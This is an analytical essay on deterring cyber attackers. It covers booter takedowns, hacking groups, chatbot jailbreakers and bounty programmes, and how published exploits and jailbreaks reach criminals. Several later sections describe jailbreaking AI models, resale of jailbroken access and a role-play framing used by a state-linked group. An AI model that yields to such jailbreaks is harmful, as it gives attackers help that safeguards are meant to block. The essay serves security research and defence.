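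Booter operators can buy a new web address as easily as the sellers of counterfeit medicines could, but they had more trouble getting their customers back. The sites that returned after the first wave of takedowns received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals. Total attacks fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks, presumably because customers had found new booters or other methods. Even this temporary fall may overstate the effect of the takedowns, since attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sets of attack data.

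Twenty-three booters stayed closed after the first wave. Most of their operators left without announcing it, but two openly gave up, offering their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance programming work. For someone who can program, the best alternative to running a booter may be a lawful job. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may remove only the less committed operators, which would explain why every booter taken down in the second wave returned.

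The NCA also set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. It wanted customers to wonder whether any booter was safe. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, most of them within a short period. On HackForums, where people had mocked the skills of British police five years earlier, posts now expressed more fear of arrest. These posts are weak evidence of a wider change because there weren't many of them and HackForums no longer seems to be a major source of booter customers.

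### Warning people who have already broken in

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments that came closer to showing how a warning affects one person, which attack counts can't do. The researchers set up decoy computers, only some of which displayed a warning banner once an intruder was inside. They recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in the first experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in the second.

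The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. Intruders saw the banner only after breaking in, so it could reduce the number only by discouraging return visits. On repeat visits, the banner shortened intrusions less if the computer had a fast connection. A fast connection makes a computer more useful to intruders, for example for flooding other people with traffic, so they probably had more reason to accept the risk.

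Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence. An offender who isn't put off completely may still do less, or take more care, to avoid punishment. Later experiments extended the idea to what intruders do once inside a system. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a surveillance message affected whether intruders typed any commands. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) examined whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions, and compared intruders who had administrator privileges with those who didn't.

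A warning may work better if people see it before they act. NSCR's *Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), a factsheet from a Dutch crime research institute, describes an experiment in which warning banners halved visits to a site offering barely legal pornography. Curious visitors to such a site are very different from people who break into computers, but they may resemble a teenager searching for a booter for the first time.

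### Lapsus$: fame, money and a return from "vacation"

The group Lapsus$ had far more to gain than a booter's customers did. In 2021 and 2022, it broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, often by tricking employees. It had eight to ten known members, some of them juveniles, mainly in Britain and Brazil. It announced its attacks to tens of thousands of followers on the messaging service Telegram and let them vote on whom to attack next.

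The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, could not attribute the attacks to a single motive. Lapsus$ said it wanted only money, yet it rarely followed up on its demands for payment. The panel also considered notoriety and amusement plausible motives. It considered ideology plausible too, because some chats contained criticism of Brazil's pandemic policies and the group had hacked the country's health ministry.

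In March 2022, police in London arrested seven people in connection with Lapsus$. Five days later, the group announced that it was "back from vacation" and posted a screenshot of stolen data. One member, an 18-year-old from Oxford, leaked clips of an unreleased video game while on bail, according to Lanterman (2023). Police made further arrests in September and October. The FBI saw no activity from the group after September and thinks the arrests were probably the reason. If so, they took about six months to work, and may have worked by removing members rather than frightening them. The panel could not rule out that some members had joined other groups.

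### Scattered Spider: attacking while on bail

Scattered Spider, a loose English-speaking group, gets into companies by impersonating employees to their IT help desks. In August and September 2024, two of its members, Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair, spent four days inside the systems of Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. Repairs cost about £25 million according to the judge, or £29 million according to the Crown Prosecution Service.

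In *R v Flowers and Jubair* (2026), published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, the judge found that the main motive was "selfish bravado heedless of the severe consequences to others". Flowers had filmed the attack and broadcast its progress to a small audience of fellow enthusiasts, which is close to the motive Max Kilger calls entrance to a social group. Jubair may also have had a financial motive. US prosecutors allege that he and other members carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). No court has yet tested those allegations.

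Flowers and Jubair both had ample warning. Police visited Flowers in October 2023 about hoax emergency calls, told him to stop and offered him a programme meant to steer young people towards legal uses of their skills, which he declined. Less than a year later, aged 17, he attacked Transport for London while on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies. He then broke into the systems of two US healthcare providers, and police caught him in the act at home. Jubair, who was 16 months older, was serving an 18-month youth rehabilitation order. The judge said he was "undeterred" by police and court appearances. Each received five and a half years in custody in July 2026.

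Arrests did not quickly stop other people from using the name Scattered Spider. In July 2025, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group*). Hackers using the name still claimed new attacks in the first months of 2026, but SecurityWeek (2026) reported in July that none had followed in recent months. The NCA says it has severely disrupted the group. Since anyone can adopt the name, its disappearance would not prove that the group's members had stopped attacking.

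### Certainty or severity

The booter cases mostly support the old belief among judges that certainty deters more than severity. Collier and colleagues list six sentencings in the period they modelled. Only two coincided with a drop in attacks, and one of those, in the vDOS case, was a suspended sentence. Titaniumstresser's operator received 24 months in custody, the longest term they describe, and no significant drop followed. Longer sentences did not produce larger falls, though six cases are too few to rule out an effect of severity.

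The decision rule suggests why. Suppose a teenager would gain 10 units, after the fee, from knocking a rival offline, and would lose 500 from a police visit. If he thinks the police never act, he attacks, and raising the penalty to 5,000 would not deter him. If he thinks there is a 3% chance of a visit, his expected loss is 15, which is more than he would gain, so he does not attack.

That can't explain Flowers and Jubair, who knew from experience that police could find them. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that lighter penalties for juveniles may not deter them from offending again, but it relied largely on the views of security researchers and on cases like Lapsus$, and it did not compare places with lighter and heavier penalties. A maximum sentence of 14 years did not stop Flowers or Jubair from attacking Transport for London. They were sentenced 22 months after the attack, and a penalty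 that distant may mean little to a 17-year-old whose previous encounters with the police ended in a warning or bail, and whose friends are watching him now.

Longer prison terms have become more common for these offenders. In November 2026, a US court sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old Scot tied to Scattered Spider, to six years for his part in stealing $11.6 million in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*). Prison largely prevents such people from attacking anyone while they serve their terms, but it will take years to see whether their sentences deter the teenagers who admired them.

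Court records also make warnings look less effective than they are. If police visit 1,000 young people and 990 stop, only the other ten will appear in court records. British police visited about 50 people who had registered with the booter LizardStresser, and planned to visit or warn 250 users of Webstresser. To learn how often a visit works, the police would have to follow everyone they warned and compare them with similar customers they had not warned.

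## People who jailbreak chatbots for fun, reputation or bounties

Police tell young hackers to stop, but AI developers pay people to attack their chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Many people look for jailbreaks as a hobby, which takes little more than a computer and patience. Developers want these hobbyists to report what they find, and want jailbreaking to be slow enough that most other people give up.

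### What jailbreakers told interviewers

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who had made language models misbehave. The interviews averaged almost an hour and took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, asked each to suggest others, and stopped interviewing when new conversations added little. The interviewees included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

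Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, mainly for fun. One described wondering whether a model would do something, then spending an hour or two absorbed in trying to make it. Another challenged friends and family to get a model to give instructions for raising the dead. Many also worried about harm. One wanted to show that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have his models under control, a motive closer to ideology than to curiosity.

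The researchers also asked about outside rewards, and many interviewees (7 to 13, as the study defines "many") mentioned social credit. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Some interviewees already attacked models for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do it. The interviewees took care to credit one another's ideas, unlike the rival Denuvo crackers.

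We can't tell from these interviews which motive is most common. Inie and colleagues wanted to map the range of motives, so they mostly avoided counting. Some interviewees may also have preferred to say they jailbroke chatbots for fun rather than for attention.

Inie and colleagues describe jailbreaking as non-malicious, but they studied only people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. They would have missed the people behind Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot for criminals. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers found it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Their sample also lacks people who tried jailbreaking and gave up, who would have been the most useful for studying deterrence.

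### Contests and careers

Since those interviews, companies have turned the hobby into a competition. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online Arena where people win prizes for getting past models' safeguards. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's community on the chat service Discord grew to about 15,000 people. Gray Swan now also offers training certificates and invites the best contestants to work on tests for its clients.

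A contestant can therefore get a puzzle, an audience, a qualification and perhaps a job from the same few hours. Under the decision rule, this raises the value of the best alternative, *A*, for someone who would otherwise attack public chatbots. A contest also lets him defeat real safeguards, which a console's developer mode did not let users do.

### Anthropic's invited bounty and public demonstration

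Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of the classifiers that protect its model Claude. These are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block anything that looks dangerous. The organisers gave participants a list of forbidden questions and challenged them to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every question.

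| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length and date | two months, finished before February 2025 | one week in February 2025 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | over 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | about 16 | about 11 |
| Prizes offered | up to $15,000 | $10,000 and $20,000, from the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

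Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of the public demonstration. Four people did on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid the four a total of $55,000 and published their names.

Money alone is unlikely to explain so much effort. The promised prizes came to about $8 per hour of participants' time, and participants could expect nothing during the first two days. The most skilled could expect to earn more than the average, and others may have overestimated their chances of winning, but many probably took part for the puzzle or the recognition.

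The two tests don't show whether the public is better than invited experts at finding jailbreaks. If participants find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, 3,000 hours of work will produce none about 44% of the time. The defences also differed. The invited experts faced a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also made no repairs during the week.

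Both tests used versions of Claude from 2024, so they reveal more about how people behave than about how secure current models are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the defence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk weakness but no universal jailbreak. The newer defence may well be stronger, but the lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of that. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time.

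Simon Willison, a software developer whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. A hobbyist who wants one forbidden answer to show his friends doesn't need a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's automated test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone would need about 23 attempts on average to get one answer, which they could make in an evening. But real attempts are not independent, and someone who fails 20 times may have run out of better ideas.

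### Bounties in 2026

OpenAI has run private bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology since 2025. The first, which also covered chemistry, offered $25,000 for getting past ten questions with one prompt and $10,000 for doing so with several. OpenAI admitted only people it had invited or vetted, and they had to keep everything secret. The newest programmes differ a good deal in what they pay and how much secrecy they demand:

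| Programme | Start | Reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $25,000 | all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| OpenAI, biology, ongoing | July 2026 | $50,000 | non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, computer attacks, Fable 5 | July 2026 | none announced | no terms announced |
| Gray Swan, AI agents | October 2026 | $300,000 in total | public contest |

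OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the questions to five but required participants to get answers to them without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward, but gave no reason for the increase. Universal jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or the company may have become keener to hear about them, so the size of the reward is a poor measure of difficulty.

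Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, and in 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 for tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it withdrew the model from everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It also announces Anthropic's newest programme, which lets researchers submit suspected jailbreaks for computer attacks through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties.

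In Gray Swan's contest, contestants try to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for users. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsor the prizes. Gray Swan also runs private contests for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements, sometimes using models without safeguards.

OpenAI's maximum payout for ordinary security flaws is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Someone with the skills for both may earn more by looking for software flaws, but the Melbourne lawyer probably doesn't have that choice.

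### More hours for each success

Jailbreaking a well-defended model now takes much longer. In the 2022–23 interviews, most people outside professional teams said they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. In the 2025 demonstration, participants spent about 925 hours for each of the four who got through all eight questions. The gap is very large, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the 925 hours include everyone's failed attempts.

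It is less clear that the extra difficulty makes hobbyists try less. The average participant in Anthropic's demonstration spent 11 hours on it. But people who enter contests are keener than most, and Anthropic's figure of 339 participants matches the number who passed the first question, so it seems to exclude those who failed it, who were the most likely to have given up early.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks the extra difficulty has put people off. He told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test the leading models. Membership of the Discord community has not fallen, but he said it would be shrinking if his company hadn't worked hard to keep people interested. He is well placed to know, but he also sells this kind of testing. His contests have also changed along with the models. Contestants used to trick a chatbot into saying something, but now they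 attack agents, which requires more technical preparation. Some may have left because they disliked the new task, even if they would still have enjoyed breaking a well-defended chatbot.

Long hours probably deter curious people less than the decision rule might imply. For someone who likes the puzzle, the first few hours add to *V*, the value of the attempt itself. Time starts to deter him only when he gets bored or has something better to do. A defence that turns an afternoon's work into a week's should therefore discourage many more hobbyists than one that turns ten minutes into an hour.

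Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Anthropic found that some methods lowered Claude's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. This loss matters to someone who wants correct instructions, but a hobbyist who only wants to show he got past the safeguards has little reason to mind.

### Account bans

Developers can close the accounts of people who keep trying to jailbreak their models, but there is no good measurement of how many then stop. We can estimate how often bans would interrupt them. Participants in Anthropic's demonstration had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, an average of nearly 900 each. If most of these exchanges looked suspicious and a developer closed each account after 50 suspicious ones, the average participant would have needed 15 or more accounts.

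Whether a ban would stop a hobbyist depends on how easily he can open another account. If he needs only a new e-mail address, each ban delays him by a few minutes. If he needs a new phone number, payment card or identity document, many hobbyists would presumably give up, while a business that resells access could treat the accounts as an expense. A ban might also prevent a skilled hobbyist from seeking a bounty, since OpenAI accepts only applicants who already have a ChatGPT account. All of this is conjecture. Strict bans could also drive away people who would have reported what they found.

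### Fast repair

Developers also fix weaknesses once they hear of them. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company has promised that a team will watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Such repairs make a known jailbreak less useful, but they may do little to reduce the reputation of the person who found it. The 100,000 people who saw the *Canterbury Tales* joke would still have seen it if OpenAI had blocked the method the next day. A repair also gives hobbyists a new puzzle. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed saw methods stop working from week to week, yet none doubted that they would keep succeeding. One experienced tester could not think of a model that his team had failed to break. That confidence dates from the early days of chatbots, when finding the next jailbreak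 might take only an afternoon. If it now takes hundreds of hours, a quick repair may be much more discouraging.

Fixing a jailbreak does more harm to people who need it to keep working, such as resellers with paying customers, than to hobbyists. People who depend on a jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret, whereas hobbyists publish their methods and so help developers fix the flaws. Inie and colleagues say this openness is part of the reason old methods stopped working so quickly.

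Developers might also be able to influence which jailbreaks earn respect. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. A low score might make a trivial jailbreak less impressive, but hobbyists could also start competing for high scores.

### Paying for secrecy

A private bounty offers money for a jailbreak that its finder might otherwise have published. This should attract someone who wants money, provided he has a reasonable chance of winning. If he thinks 100 hours of work would give him a 5% chance at OpenAI's $50,000, his expected winnings are $2,500, or $25 an hour. With a 1% chance, they are $5 an hour.

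Jailbreakers who want recognition give up much of it when they sign OpenAI's agreement, because they can't publish their prompts or findings. The reward has to make up for that loss. A developer can give more credit than this. For its public demonstration, Anthropic named the winners but described their methods only in general terms, so they could point to their success without giving others a working jailbreak.

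Nobody seems to have measured whether private bounties reduce the number of jailbreaks that people publish. The companies report how many people entered and what they found, but not what those people would otherwise have done. OpenAI could get some evidence by tracking how many jailbreaks similar accepted and rejected applicants go on to publish. If it chose at random among equally qualified applicants and the rejected ones published more, the bounty would probably be diverting effort as intended. Even then, some of the difference would come from the non-disclosure agreement, which stops accepted applicants from publishing even if they still want to.

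### Whether a hard challenge attracts better attackers

A company that dares the public to break its defence may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Anthropic's public demonstration drew more hours of work in a week than its invitation-only bounty had in two months, roughly ten times as many per day. The extra hours don't show that difficulty was the attraction, because anyone could enter the demonstration and Anthropic also offered cash and publicity. To separate these effects, someone would have to offer the same prizes for an easy target and a hard one.

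Fredrikson's account of a shrinking pool doesn't rule out this attraction, because a harder target may, as with Denuvo, drive away most casual attackers while giving more prestige to the few who can still succeed. The Fable 5 incident might add to that prestige, since it showed that even a minor jailbreak could get a leading model withdrawn.

Attracting skilled people is less of a problem for an AI developer than it was for Denuvo, whose attackers released their cracks to the public. A participant who reports a jailbreak gives the developer a chance to fix it before anyone uses it for harm. But he may also learn how to defeat the safeguards and then keep his best method for himself or sell it. Prizes make reporting more attractive, but a single prize may be worth less to him than a steady monthly income from selling jailbroken access.

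## How published exploits reach attackers with other motives

Publishing a jailbreak helps developers fix the weakness, but until they do, it also saves work for anyone who wants to misuse the model. The same has long been true of software flaws, which people look for out of curiosity or for credit and then publish. Criminals and governments use the published flaws for their own purposes. Similarly, pirates used console hacks that hobbyists had made to run Linux. A defender who considers only the people able to break a system may overlook a much larger group who can use a published method but could not have found it themselves.

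### From a demonstration to a tool

The route often starts when a researcher finds a flaw and reports it to the software's maker. The maker writes a patch, a repair that users have to install, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE. The researcher or someone else then publishes a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates the flaw. Another person turns it into a tool that works reliably on many machines, and sells it, rents it out or gives it away to people who only have to run it.

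The researcher is paid mainly in *V*, the value of the attempt itself, and in the respect of other specialists. Publication lowers the cost of an attack, *C*, for everyone else, and packaging lowers it again. Patching then reduces the chance of success, *p*. Consider a profit seeker who would gain 60 units from a successful attack and expects to lose 5 through punishment. He attacks only if his margin, after subtracting the cost and the expected punishment, is more than the 5 units that his best alternative is worth. The costs here are invented:

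| Stage | *C* | *p* | Margin | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has published anything | 100 | 0.5 | −75 | no |
| Someone publishes a demonstration | 30 | 0.5 | −5 | no |
| Someone packages it as a tool | 3 | 0.5 | 22 | yes |
| Most victims have installed the patch | 3 | 0.1 | −2 | no |

In this example, the demonstration alone isn't enough to make him attack. A more skilled attacker who could adapt it for 10 units would have a margin of 15 and could start at once. So publication first helps people who can almost write the exploit themselves, and the larger group follows once the tool is available.

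### Attacks before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, measured how much attacks increase once a flaw becomes public. A zero-day attack uses a flaw that nobody has disclosed yet. The researchers used records from 11 million computers, collected by the antivirus company Symantec, where both had worked. They listed malicious files known to exploit particular flaws, then searched the download history for the date each file first appeared. They identified a zero-day attack when a file had appeared before the flaw it exploited was disclosed.

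They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and 15 of the flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. Attackers also moved quickly to exploit flaws that had not been zero-days. Of those disclosed between 2008 and 2011 and eventually exploited, 42% came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

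The 100,000-fold rise is the largest for any of the flaws, and it started from very few attacks. It is also a rise in the number of different malicious files, which attackers can multiply by repackaging the same exploit. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole rise and think many attackers copied exploits that had already worked. But their method probably undercounts early attacks. It could trace a file only if Symantec's antivirus program was later updated to recognise it, so it might miss a file that an attacker used briefly and abandoned. It missed about eight zero-day flaws a year that Symantec's analysts knew of.

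### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Cheap new exploits don't always replace old ones. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes attackers who hit large numbers of machines and won't pay for a new exploit while the old one still brings in enough revenue. They seldom build their own tools and mostly take them from a shared pool, for example by buying them in underground markets. In the model, their revenue can be respect on hacker forums as well as money.

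The attacker postpones a new exploit if

*C* / (*rN*) > [*δ* / (*λ* + *δ*)] × Δ*θ*

Here *C* is the cost of developing the exploit, and *rN* is the most he could expect to earn if he could attack all *N* target machines. Δ*θ* is the share of machines that the new exploit would add to those he can already attack. *λ* is the rate at which owners patch, and *δ* is how heavily he discounts future income.

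Suppose *rN* is $1 million, the new exploit would add 20% of the machines, and *δ* is 0.2 a year. If owners patch 90% of machines within six months, *λ* is about 4.6 a year. The right-hand side is then about 0.0083, so he postpones any exploit that costs more than about $8,300. A published exploit he could adapt for $500 would be worth using immediately. But if the new flaw is in a software version he can already attack, the exploit adds no machines, and he has no reason to pay for it.

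Allodi and colleagues tested the model on two million attack signatures from Symantec. In pairs of attacks on the same computer, the second usually exploited the same flaw as the first. A new flaw became the more likely target only after about 800 days. Attackers therefore seem to ignore most published flaws because they already have an exploit that works. However, the data are more than a decade old, and a fall in the development cost, *C*, would shorten the delay. As *C* approaches zero, the model's attacker can adopt new exploits at any time.

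### Public exploit code as a warning sign

Defenders can't patch everything at once, so they try to predict which flaws attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates each day how likely each flaw is to be exploited within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists publicly available exploit code among the system's inputs, along with the age of the flaw, the software's maker and online mentions. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that a new version of the system was 82% better than earlier models at distinguishing flaws that attackers exploit.

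Public exploit code alone is a weak predictor of attacks. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites earlier work by Allodi and Massacci, who concluded that a demonstration exploit in ExploitDB, a public archive, was not a good indicator of real attacks. The security company VulnCheck (2026) counted exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws catalogued in 2025. According to CyberScoop, attackers exploited only 422 of that year's more than 40,000 new flaws by the end of the year. Even if all 422 had public exploits, about 96% of the flaws with public exploits had no known attacks by then.

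Many of these exploits don't work. VulnCheck attributes part of the growth in public exploits to AI-generated code, much of which is broken or fake. According to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a code repository because it contains no exploit. Having to find the exploits that work slightly raises *C* for attackers, but it also wastes defenders' time.

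### Why the correlation exaggerates the effect of publishing

A flaw with a public exploit can be more likely to be attacked even if publishing the exploit made no difference. Researchers and criminals both prefer easily exploited flaws in widely used software, so they would often choose the same ones independently.

Attacks also sometimes begin before an exploit is published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws newly confirmed as exploited in the first half of 2026. It found evidence that 23% of them were exploited on or before the day the flaw's catalogue entry appeared. An exploit published after that might have spread the attacks but can't have started them. Researchers may even write a demonstration exploit partly because attacks are already under way.

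Publication also makes attacks easier to see, because defenders use the code to write detection rules. Disclosure usually comes with a patch, which also reveals where the flaw was. Bilge and Dumitras measured what happened after disclosure, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of releasing exploit code. Allodi and colleagues cite Mitra and Ransbotham, who found that untimely disclosure did not seem to increase the volume of attacks.

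Tracing one exploit from person to person avoids some of these problems, because copied code is good evidence that the second attacker relied on the first. But it doesn't show what the second attacker would have done without the code.

### Mirai and EternalBlue

Mirai took over cameras, routers and other household devices by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, then used them to flood targets with traffic. Its makers, three young Americans, wanted to make money and beat rival *Minecraft* hosting businesses. At the end of September 2016, one of them posted the source code on HackForums, apparently so that having the code would no longer mark someone as one of its makers.

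Other people quickly built their own versions. In October, an attack using one of them overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and made many large websites unreachable. A person who was a minor at the time later admitted taking part and said the intended target was Sony's PlayStation Network. For someone with a gamer's motive, the release had reduced *C* from writing and testing a new program to modifying an existing one. The release also gave defenders the list of passwords, but many owners didn't know their cameras needed attention, so *p* fell slowly.

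EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. According to Microsoft, it came from the US National Security Agency, which had the budget to develop such tools for spying. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, for reasons that remain unclear.

In May, the WannaCry program used EternalBlue, an exploit made for espionage, to spread around the world, locking files and demanding ransoms. It badly disrupted British hospitals. In June, within three months of the exploit's release, NotPetya used it too. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no working way to recover their files, so its purpose was almost certainly destruction. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

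A patch had been available for two months when WannaCry appeared, so the leak was dangerous largely because so many machines were still unpatched. EternalBlue probably wasn't responsible for all of NotPetya's damage either, since NotPetya first reached victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and could also use stolen passwords to spread to computers that had the patch. A state that wanted to damage Ukraine would very likely have attacked without EternalBlue, though it might have reached fewer machines.

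Attackers with other motives can now start using a published flaw within days. In February 2026, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public after an autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers saw one group of attackers use the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. Between them, the groups stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, among other things. With six groups using it, the flaw was not one group's secret discovery, but they could have worked from the announcement or the patch instead of copying an exploit.

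Attackers also look for vulnerable targets before they use a new exploit. After researchers announced a serious WordPress flaw in July 2026, SANS (2026), a security training organisation, at first saw mostly attempts to test whether sites were vulnerable, though one of its readers had already captured a complete exploit.

### Public jailbreaks and repackaged chatbots

Criminals and states also use jailbreaks, but many of their methods are so simple that they may not have needed to copy anyone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group called UNC2814 telling Gemini, Google's AI model, to act as a security expert auditing a router. Google does not say where the group learned this method.

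There is better evidence that attackers reuse hobbyists' and researchers' work on software flaws. Someone packaged more than 85,000 old cases from WooYun, a Chinese platform where people reported flaws for bounties, as an add-on for Anthropic's Claude. People had written these reports between 2010 and 2016 to get flaws fixed, but Google saw attackers experimenting with the add-on to make a model search code more like an experienced specialist. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and check whether published exploits worked. An AI model can therefore do much of the sorting of working exploits from fake ones that an attacker would otherwise have to do.

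People who can't jailbreak a model can pay someone else for access. Sellers advertised Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted AI made for crime, but in the February edition of the tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Kriminal.ai similarly resold access to Grok. A subscription spares customers the skill and time that jailbreaking takes, but a developer that identifies the seller's accounts can cut off all his customers at once. Google disabled the accounts it linked to Xanthorox, though such services can replace lost accounts with access keys that thieves steal and resell.

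Google's reports describe cases but don't count attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Gemini refused when UNC795, a group based in China, asked it to create forbidden tools. But the group used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, so it presumably still got useful help. Another group got past the safeguards of several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to produce instructions that tricked Mac users into installing a program that steals data. A refusal by Gemini also doesn't show that the attacker failed, since they could have tried another model.

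Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to safeguards. In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for an undisclosed flaw. They planned to use it on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In February, Google had seen no breakthroughs by state-backed groups or criminals, but by November its Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers who deploy teams of AI agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system exploited already patched flaws without human input. The person running it may no longer need anyone to publish a packaged tool, because an agent can build one from a patch or an announcement.

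### Whether researchers should publish

Researchers have argued for decades about how much to reveal about security flaws. Supporters of full disclosure want to publish flaws at once, even before a patch exists. They argue that companies put off repairs until customers know about the danger, and that an attacker may already be using the flaw in secret. Their opponents object that publication gives a means of attack to many people who would otherwise not have one. Bilge and Dumitras note that most people on both sides expect disclosure to increase attacks. The two sides disagree about whether faster patching justifies the additional attacks.

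The number of break-ins that follow the disclosure of a flaw depends heavily on how quickly owners install patches. Suppose disclosure leads to 1,000 break-ins a day at first, and the rate then falls in proportion to the number of unpatched machines. If owners take six months to patch 90% of machines, there will be about 79,000 break-ins in total, compared with about 6,100 if they take two weeks. A group that kept the flaw secret and broke into ten machines a day for 312 days would break into 3,120. With these invented numbers, disclosure leads to more break-ins even when patching is fast. It could still be the better choice if the secret group targeted hospitals or dissidents, or would have continued for years.

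Disclosure also makes secret exploits a worse investment. Bilge and Dumitras describe buyers who pay for an exploit in instalments and stop once a patch appears. Anyone who expects a flaw to become public soon has less reason to spend months developing an exploit for it.

Many researchers compromise by telling the company first and publishing after a deadline. Others announce the flaw but hold back the exploit to give owners time to patch. AI may make this delay less useful. Google's researchers told Greig that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches, announcements and demonstration exploits than to search for unknown flaws. If so, attackers can still work from the patch and the announcement when the exploit is withheld.

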